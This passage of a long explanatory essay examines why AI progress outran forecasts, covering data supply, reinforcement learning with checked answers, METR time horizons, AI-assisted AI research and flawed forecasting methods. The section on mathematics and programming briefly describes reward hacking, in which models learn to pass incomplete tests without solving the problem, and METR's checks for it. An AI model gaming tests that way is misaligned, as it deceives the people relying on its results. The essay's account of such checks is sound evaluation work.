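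Levine points out that models trained to predict video have not gained the abilities that language models have, despite the huge supply of video. He thinks this is because text records the results of human thought, while video mostly shows the world, so the model has to work out the rest. Another possibility is that video contains so much irrelevant detail that learning from it takes far more computation.

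Self-driving cars fit the prediction badly. Progress was slow even though cars can record what drivers see and how they move the wheel and pedals, and companies have had billions of miles of driving to learn from. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, had a perfect ride in an early Google car in about 2014, but in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he said that self-driving was still far from finished. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had few cars, was not yet economical and relied on remote human operators.

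Karpathy's explanation is reliability. He describes a "march of nines", in which each added nine takes about the same amount of work, so going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Patel mentions that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles. A car that makes one every four miles might look impressive in a demonstration, but it would need five successive tenfold improvements to match a human. A language model can be useful long before it is that reliable. For example, a mathematician can discard 99 failed proofs and keep the one that works, while a car has to get nearly every turn right the first time.

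In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), Levine adds that the self-driving cars of 2009 were bad at recognising their surroundings and had no common sense. They could not infer what might happen on a floor with a "slippery" sign, as a language model can. He expects household robots to progress faster than cars did, because they can start with small jobs and correct most of their mistakes. If he is right, human text will have helped with physical work as well.

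The supply of recorded human skill explains fairly well why language models advanced faster than robots, but not why self-driving cars advanced slowly. Fast progress seems to need both plentiful data and a task in which mistakes do little harm.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" many people cite in support of language models, thinks they are the wrong foundation for intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models learn what a person did in a given situation. He wants machines to learn from experience instead, by acting, seeing what happens and adjusting. When Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." He argued that without a goal, a model has no standard for whether what it wrote was right, and so has no real knowledge to build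 on.

Sutton also pointed out that a model in use does not learn from surprises. If a person gives it an unexpected answer, its parameters stay the same. Animals learn all the time, and he thinks understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel replied the following month in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, arguing that imitation and learning from experience work well together. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward. A model with random parameters will never produce a proof of an olympiad problem, but one trained on a lot of mathematics sometimes will. Patel borrowed a comparison between human text and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, one of the inventors of sequence-to-sequence learning. Both are in limited supply, but an economy could hardly have moved from water wheels to solar panels without fossil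 fuels.

Karpathy's experience supports Patel. In OpenAI's early years he worked on a program that learned to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys mostly at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Developers now train such programs successfully by starting from a language model. Karpathy also doubts that animals start from nothing, since a zebra can run within minutes of being born. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical substitute for the evolution that gave animals their inborn abilities.

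Patel conceded that today's models can't learn continuously, need far too much data and depend on a limited supply of human writing. He expects that if language models reach general intelligence, the systems they build will be closer to what Sutton wants.

Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics was different from learning about the physical world because a model can have the goal of finding a proof, so the mathematical breakthroughs of 2026 do not refute him. His objection is also mostly about where language models will end up, and he and Patel largely agree on why the models advanced so quickly. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They improved enormously by using computation to absorb the internet, but he expects their dependence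 on human knowledge to hold them back eventually.

### How much text is left

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. It expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock.

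Training datasets for language models had been doubling about every six months since the early 2010s, according to *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026). At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in mid-2024 would have grown to 300 trillion by late 2026. But Potter puts the training data for the largest models of October 2026 at tens of trillions of tokens, so growth has probably slowed.

Much of the web is also poor material. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder describes a 6.1-terabyte collection of web pages that shrank to 750 gigabytes once researchers removed repeated passages, cookie notices and other junk.

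Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of good text had begun to slow language models' improvement by 2025, but that new techniques such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace.

Developers can also have models write training text. Forethought reports that models often learn less from this text than from human writing, and that models trained only on it often do worse than models trained on both. Part of the problem is a lack of variety. Models learn about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, and a few machine-written papers about a new invention would be a poor substitute. Human examples are therefore still valuable, and OpenAI has reportedly hired former investment bankers to build financial models for its systems to learn from.

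Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "just a big mistake", because any program that generates it will be far simpler than the real world. His colleague Khurram Javed added that human experts still have to decide which synthetic data is good. When the interviewer objected that some newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to build and keep correcting those simulators.

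This criticism is strongest for physical and social tasks and much weaker where a computer can check the answer. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started from human play. The rules determined who had won, so nobody had to judge the quality of the data. Computers can check some proofs and programs in a similar way.

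The supply of human text is less helpful for explaining when progress happened. Much of this text already existed in 2014, but developers could use it to train capable models only once they had suitable networks and enough computation. The supply of text also cannot explain why progress sped up after September 2024, when good new text was becoming harder to find.

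## Reinforcement learning and the faster pace since 2024

By 2024 many forecasters had learned to expect larger training runs and steady gains from them. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, departed from this pattern in September 2024. The main change was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the model's answers.

Developers already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful, but the reward came from people's ratings of the answers. Ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and people sometimes prefer a persuasive wrong answer. Automatic checks cost little, so developers can run them millions of times.

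### Learning from checked answers

Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 4 nor 6. There are 250 multiples of 4 and 166 multiples of 6, and subtracting both leaves 584. But this subtracts the 83 multiples of 12 twice, so adding them back once gives the right answer, 667. Current models solve this easily, but training works the same way on hard problems.

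The model writes several solutions, say eight, which differ because the program picks each token partly at random. Perhaps four solutions don't account for the overlap and end with 584, two mistakenly add back the multiples of 24 and end with 625, and two reach the correct answer, 667. A checking program gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct solutions are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below.

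The training program then makes every token in the correct solutions slightly more probable and every token in the wrong ones slightly less. In its simplest form, it moves the parameters $w$ in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_w \ln p_w(a_i \mid q)$$

Here $q$ is the problem, $a_i$ is one of the $n$ attempts, $r_i$ is its reward and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Backpropagation can calculate the last part, $\nabla_w \ln p_w(a_i \mid q)$, which is the direction that would make that attempt more probable. Pretraining uses the same logarithm, but on text that people wrote, and makes all of it more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, and the text becomes more or less probable depending on its reward.

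One such step might raise the chance of a correct answer from 25% to 26%, and developers repeat it on a huge number of problems. The reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches 667 by luck gets the same reward as a sound one. Over many problems, though, good habits such as looking for overlaps appear more often in successful solutions than in failed ones, so training makes them more common.

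If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, compared with 0.6% for a model that succeeds once in 10,000. Earlier models failed at hard problems so consistently that training had few successes to reinforce, which is probably one reason the method took off only in 2024.

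In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek clearly demonstrated the effect of reinforcement learning. It applied the method to a pretrained model without first showing the model worked examples of reasoning. The model, R1-Zero, went from solving 16% of the problems in a difficult American high-school competition to more than 70%. Its solutions also became much longer during training, because longer ones succeeded more often.

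### More computation at answer time

Long solutions help partly because a transformer does about the same amount of calculation for each token, roughly two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters that answers "667" immediately does only a few hundred billion operations. Writing 2,000 tokens of working first increases that about a thousandfold and lets the model use earlier results in later steps.

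Showing its working can also help a model catch mistakes. In the example, the model could try its method on the numbers from 1 to 12. Listing them shows that eight are divisible by neither 4 nor 6, but both of the mistaken methods give seven. The model can then look for the error before answering. People had been asking models to show their working for years, but reinforcement learning made the working much more useful.

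Another way to use more computation is to generate many solutions and take the most common answer. This would have failed with the eight solutions above, because the most common answer, 584, was wrong. It works once the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. R1-Zero's score rose to about 87% when DeepSeek's researchers used this method.

If a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof written in Lean, a model needs only one successful attempt. A model with a 1% chance per attempt would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that lacks the crucial idea may fail every time. Still, using more compute to answer a question can partly make up for a weaker model, and forecasts based only on training compute leave this out.

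### Why mathematics and programming came first

Mathematics and programming suit this kind of training unusually well because there are many problems with known answers, and a computer can compare a number or run a program's tests within seconds. If the tests are incomplete, however, a model can learn to pass them without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses both software and human reviewers to look for this when it tests models, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

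Choosing a good research project is much harder to practise in this way, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right, and experts may still disagree. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended work to METR's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but we would expect such results if automatic checking had driven much of the recent progress.

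### How much faster models improved

Epoch AI got the rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others by fitting two lines to the record scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The line for reasoning models covers thirteen models, from o1-mini to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line for others covers ten, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line starts almost 5 points higher, which is about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

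Claude Fable 5 scored 162. Models would not have reached that score until 2029 on the older trend, so a forecaster who had extended it would have been about three years behind by the middle of 2026.

This helps explain why people who had accepted scaling were surprised again. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 had little evidence of a faster trend, because only two reasoning models had set records on the index by then. Forecasters in late 2025 had a full year of evidence.

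Reasoning training may not explain the whole change. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out, and found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. That date could easily be off by some months, because the break was fitted to so few models. But models without reasoning training also began improving faster. Their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months before April 2024, and then by 10 points in the next 11 months. Better data could be the reason, or developers may have been using some of the new training on models that Epoch counts as non-reasoning models.

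Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later models left out of the fit. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The best description overall was a jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by progress two to three times as fast as before. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

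The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike in the work that developers have recently trained them for. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would have been hard to detect. Epoch also points out that developers adopted long written reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more computation at answer time within a few months of each other. These measures can't show how much each change contributed.

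### Longer tasks

METR's time horizon measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete. Skilled professionals first do most of the tasks to establish how long they take a person. METR then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the model should succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model usually finishes much faster.

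Time horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 40 minutes for the full version of o1 in December 2024 and about three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, according to Understanding AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the horizon's doubling time over three periods, all ending in late 2025.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
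| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The most recent rate is the least certain. METR had just revised its collection of tasks, and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old collection. It had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who by then worked at METR, forecast what the horizon would be at the end of the year. The best model could then do tasks of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year's end, and Cotra raised this to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

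Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released on February 5, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate was extremely rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She relied less on the estimate than on the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 tasks that should take a person more than eight hours.

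Twelve hours was only half of Cotra's forecast, but almost eleven months remained. Even at the slow rate of growth since 2019, the horizon would grow from 12 hours to 38 by the end of December. It would reach 69 hours at the rate since 2023, and about 157 at the rate since 2024. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours.

By November, the best models could do tasks that take a person about 40 hours, or a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. That was at the top of Cotra's original range but well short of her new guess. The comparison is loose because METR had changed the tasks again, but she still seems to have been too cautious in January and may have overcorrected in March. In January, she knew about the faster recent trend but gave it only a little weight.

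### Whether the faster pace is temporary

Reinforcement learning may have produced quick gains because developers had barely used it on hard problems before. A company that used 99 units of computation on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning could increase the reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only roughly doubling its total computation. Another tenfold increase would make the total about 5.5 times larger. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the company's total computation supply, and progress might slow.

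The AI company xAI said it had trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, using reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. If the early growth in reinforcement learning were the only cause of the faster pace, one might expect a slowdown soon afterwards.

Epoch's scores do not show a slowdown. The record rose at about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This makes the simplest version of the temporary-boost idea unlikely, but it does not rule out a temporary boost. Other companies may have taken longer than xAI to scale up reinforcement learning, or something else may have driven progress as the first gains faded.

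A temporary boost would still have lasting effects. Suppose time horizons had doubled every 89 days for two years and then gone back to doubling every 196 days. Models would stay about two and a half years ahead of the old trend. Forecasters who relied on that trend would be right about the later rate of progress but would expect each milestone too late.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

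AI could also be helping researchers build better AI. The most detailed outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

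The main evidence that Anthropic was improving its models faster came from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

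Outsiders can't check that guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Epoch's public scores give only weak support for a second acceleration. If one splits the record scores at October 2025, as METR did, the rate rises from about 13 points a year to 18, which is also 1.4 times as fast. But the acceleration disappears if one splits them at August 2025.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. The acceleration of 2024 was mainly OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistance with OpenAI's acceleration, since coding agents were not good enough in 2024, so Anthropic's may not need a different cause. This explanation fits METR's view that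 other factors mattered in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's judgement about the months since then, though the evidence for that judgement is mostly secret.

It is easier to say when AI could have started to help. The amount of code added per engineer at Anthropic was about constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and by the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In May 2026, METR (2026) still thought that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own in key fields. By July, it was plausible that newer models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

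To double the pace of progress, AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from both training compute and better methods, and AI assistance mainly speeds up the methods. If $c$ is the growth rate of compute and $s$ is the growth rate of efficiency, both on a logarithmic scale, then doubling the total without extra compute means that efficiency has to grow faster by a factor of

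$$\frac{2(c+s)-c}{s} = 2+\frac{c}{s}$$

If compute grows fivefold and efficiency tenfold each year, as Epoch estimates, efficiency would have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't provide it. If labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of efficiency gains rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to get through about seven times as much work. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because the easiest improvements get used up sooner.

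Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times, which seems to agree, but other evidence points to smaller effects. In a survey by METR (2026), people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and METR had reasons to think even these estimates were too high. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which people tried to make a training program run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6, a model four months older, achieved in eight. This is a large improvement, but it covers one task with an easily measured result. Anthropic's staff may have reported a larger effect because their internal models are much better than the public ones, or because they overestimate how much they gain.

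Data from inside OpenAI and Google are another reason for caution. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the companies' data with benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that models can complete with 80% success. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. AI may therefore be helping researchers at those companies less than its benchmark scores suggest.

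AI assistance came too late to explain the acceleration of 2024, and it probably explains little of the progress in 2025. It could explain a good part of Anthropic's progress in 2026, though the time gained so far is limited. If AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast for all ten months from January to October, Anthropic would have gained about seven months. The real gain was probably smaller, because the models were less helpful earlier in the year.

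The acceleration that began in 2024 had added about three years of progress by mid-2026, which makes it by far the larger effect. The gain was probably greater in mathematics, where answers are easiest to check, than on an index that averages many subjects. But the forecasts that researchers gave in a December 2024 survey were off by almost three decades for the Millennium problems. A few years of unexpected progress could produce an error that large only if the researchers had also greatly overestimated how far models still had to go.

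## Whether poor forecasting or flattering tests explain the surprise

Part of the surprise may have come from poor forecasting methods, or from tests that made models look more capable than they are, and had little to do with the models themselves. There is evidence for both, but neither explains every wrong forecast equally well.

### Caution learned from earlier hype

AI researchers had earlier made the opposite mistake, expecting progress much too soon. In a report for Open Philanthropy on the field's early predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) found that optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years. In 1962 he predicted that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978, and by 1970 his estimate was about 1994.

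After about 1973, few experts considered human-level machines possible in the medium term. When the field recovered in the early 1980s, some older researchers warned their younger colleagues not to promise too much.

Muehlhauser thinks people often exaggerate the early hype about AI. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought they would take longer. Still, later researchers had good reason to be careful, because the 59% who expected such machines within 50 years had all been too hopeful by 2022.

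This caution was still common at the 2022 forecasting tournament. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster and participant, who recalls that many of the others suspected recent AI progress was just more hype. He understood why, because anyone who followed AI through the headlines would have seen 75 years of hype, with AI always said to be about 30 years away.

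The researchers who answered the 2016 survey expected progress in robotics and games sooner than it came. General caution would have made their forecasts too slow in those areas too, so it can't fully explain why language models surprised them.

### Little time and little expertise

The tournament's organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 of its 59 questions and encouraged them to discuss more, which McCluskey thought spread the debate too thinly. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the 169 participants. One person thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes, and had not come across the existing research.

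Lack of time was probably the smaller problem. Steinhardt's group spent only an hour on its successful 2022 forecasts, but its members knew how the models were improving. The Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, and most did not want to change their minds.

This explains the superforecasters' errors fairly well, but it is a poor explanation for the forecasts of slow progress in AI Impacts' surveys, because the respondents had all published at major AI conferences.

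### The wording of survey questions

Those surveys have a different weakness. The 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and also when machines could do the same for every occupation. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The researchers' combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2110 for occupations, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

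It also mattered whether the survey asked for a date or a probability. Half of the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a given chance, and the other half gave the chance within a given number of years. These are the median answers:

| Machines can do | Asked for a date | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 50% chance in 20 years | 30% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years |
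| Every occupation | 50% chance in 70 years | 2% within 20 years, 10% within 50 years |

In questions about tasks, asking for a probability rather than a date moved the even-odds date from 20 years away to 40. If such a small change in wording can move a forecast by decades, the median date of 2054 for solving a Millennium problem was not a precise prediction.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. In Adamczewski's reanalysis, the middle half of the experts put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%, so some must have been much less surprised by later events than others.

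Question wording does less to explain why nearly all the wrong forecasts underestimated progress. Asking for dates produces earlier forecasts than asking for probabilities, and the earlier of the two headline results, 2047, got far more publicity than 2110. If anything, the published version of the survey made researchers look more optimistic than they were.

### Pressure towards moderate dates

Forecasters may also have avoided early dates because they didn't want to look foolish. Muehlhauser quotes the AI scientist Drew McDermott, who wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". Half a century later, people still ridiculed Eric Schmidt for a correct prediction about mathematics.

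People can move towards the consensus even when nobody ridicules them. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. The tournament's estimates were far lower, and he reduced his to 20–25% even though he found the participants' arguments weak. This forecast was about danger, but the same habit would lead someone with an unusual view of AI progress to predict dates closer to the consensus.

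These anecdotes don't show how large the effect was. Deferring to others is also usually sensible, since most people with unusual forecasts are wrong.

### Straight lines and S-shaped curves

Another mistake is to treat every percentage point on a benchmark as equal. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, staying near zero at first, rising quickly through the middle and flattening near 100%.

To allow for this, a forecaster can convert a score $p$, written as a fraction, into log-odds:

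$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a model's odds of solving a typical problem grow by the same factor every year, the log-odds rise by the same amount every year. A rise from 2% to 4% adds about 0.71 to the log-odds and a rise from 10% to 20% adds about 0.81, so the two are similar amounts of progress even though the second covers five times as many percentage points. A rise from 10% to 12% covers the same number of points as the rise from 2% to 4% but adds only 0.20.

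Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who then expects two more points every year is assuming, probably without noticing, that progress will slow sharply. The table compares that forecast with one in which the log-odds keep rising by 0.71 a year.

| Year | Two points a year | Steady rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 8% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 26% |
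| 5 | 12% | 42% |
| 6 | 14% | 60% |
| 8 | 18% | 86% |

The two forecasts are hard to tell apart after two years, but by the sixth the straight line is 46 points too low.

Near the top of the scale, a straight line gives a forecast that is too high rather than too low, because going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75 to the log-odds, slightly more than going from 2% to 4%. This may partly explain why *AI 2027* and the AI Digest respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the best model already scored above 70% by the start of 2025.

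It doesn't explain the early miss on MATH, however. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected the score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022 and to 52% by June 2025. In log-odds, that is a rise of 0.67 by June 2022 and 0.67 in each of the next three years, so their forecasts followed an almost perfect S-curve. The actual rise by June 2022 was 2.6, nearly four times as large. The forecasters got the shape of the curve right but underestimated its speed. The benchmark was only a few months old, so they had hardly any trend to extend.

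### Whether better methods would have been enough

Where a trend exists, extending it is hard to beat as a forecasting method. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament did no better than a simple rule that extended past trends, although that result covers all the tournament's subjects, not just AI.

Extending trends has reduced the errors in AI forecasts but not eliminated them. Cotra's January 2026 forecast, which extended the trend in time horizons and allowed for slightly faster progress, was still too low, but by much less than most of the forecasts in mathematics. The bigger danger is that the trend changes, as it did on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024.

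Forecasters can also be wrong to expect such a change. According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached about three hours. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with about every 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster than before, but the big jump did not happen.

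The Millennium problems were harder to forecast because models had solved none of them. A score of 0% has log-odds of minus infinity, so forecasters had no trend to extrapolate. They could look at progress on easier problems, such as those in FrontierMath, but would still have had to guess how much harder a Millennium problem was.

Most of the researchers in the December 2024 survey seem to have guessed far too high, expecting a wait of thirty years when it took 21 months. Measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, models progressed about as much in those 21 months as they would have in four years at the old pace. So even if the researchers assumed the old pace would continue, they expected models to need about seven times as much progress as they did. Progress in mathematics was probably faster than progress on the index, which would make the ratio smaller, but it would have to have been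 seven times as fast to account for the whole difference.

A large part of the biggest miss was a forecasting error, in which researchers misjudged how far machines were from solving a famous open problem. Better forecasting methods might have persuaded them to give a wider range of dates, but would not have fixed most of the error, because nobody had a way to measure how hard such a problem would be for a machine.

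### Whether tests exaggerate progress

Flattering tests can't explain why forecasts of test scores were wrong. Steinhardt's forecasters had to predict the score on MATH, and they got it wrong whether or not MATH is a good measure of mathematical ability. Flattering tests could explain only a different surprise, that models seem able to do so much more than people expected.

A test is most obviously misleading when its problems are in the training text, because a model may have memorised the answers and so score too high. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). But OpenAI also found that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low.

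Memorised answers don't help with new problems. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new ones every year, and models still reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. They have also done well on FrontierMath, whose problems are unpublished.

Capability also has no natural unit. The Mohs scale of hardness has the same problem, because it ranks minerals only by which can scratch which. Diamond is 10 and corundum is 9, but diamond is several times harder. The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models in a sensible order, but the distances between them depend on the curve Epoch assumes when it converts benchmark scores into capability, and on which benchmarks people chose to build.

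METR's time horizons also have this problem, even though they are measured in familiar units. A tenfold increase in the time a task takes a person doesn't always make it harder for a model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a fixed relationship between task length and difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

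This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, because the tenfold rise in time horizons from GPT-4 to o1 was mostly within the range where longer tasks were barely harder. The later rise to several hours was beyond that range. Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities that matter for AI research as "getting harder to measure", so future comparisons may be even less certain.

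Test designers also prefer tasks that a computer can grade, and these are the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most. This choice of tasks matters because models can match experts on many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern jaggedness. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did worse on them.

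### How models do on real work

AI companies have begun to publish figures on the tasks their own researchers give to models. Naam compared the figures from OpenAI and Google with benchmarks for the same models, at the same 80% success rate, and the benchmarks implied task lengths 33 to 41 times as long. The task lengths in the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

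The difference was larger still for the most capable models available on September 1. Benchmarks implied that these models could do 26.7-hour tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal figures were only about 12 and 9 minutes.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports how often coding agents at the company completed research tasks without human help.

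| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, doubling the length of a task lowered the log-odds of success by about 0.46. If the same rate holds for shorter tasks, the agents would have succeeded half the time on tasks of about 2.2 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. A line drawn through two data points is weak evidence, but the 16-minute estimate is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratio implies.

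The same calculation suggests that Naam's choice of an 80% success rate makes the gap look wider. At a 50% success rate, the best models could do tasks of about 40 hours on METR's tests in November. That is about 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated for OpenAI's research tasks, which is still a large gap but much smaller than 133 times. The comparison is loose because the dates and models differ.

Critics have raised several objections to Naam's argument. One is that some tasks may be impossible. If nobody could do a fifth of what researchers ask for, no model could succeed 80% of the time at any task length. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. METR found no bottleneck to further acceleration at Anthropic, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but the public version of its study left out the strongest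 evidence.

OpenAI's figures also depend on what counts as help. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out uncertain cases. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction in a day's work may still save a researcher most of the day, even though it isn't working independently.

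OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users at the company were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, so researchers there evidently find them worth using.

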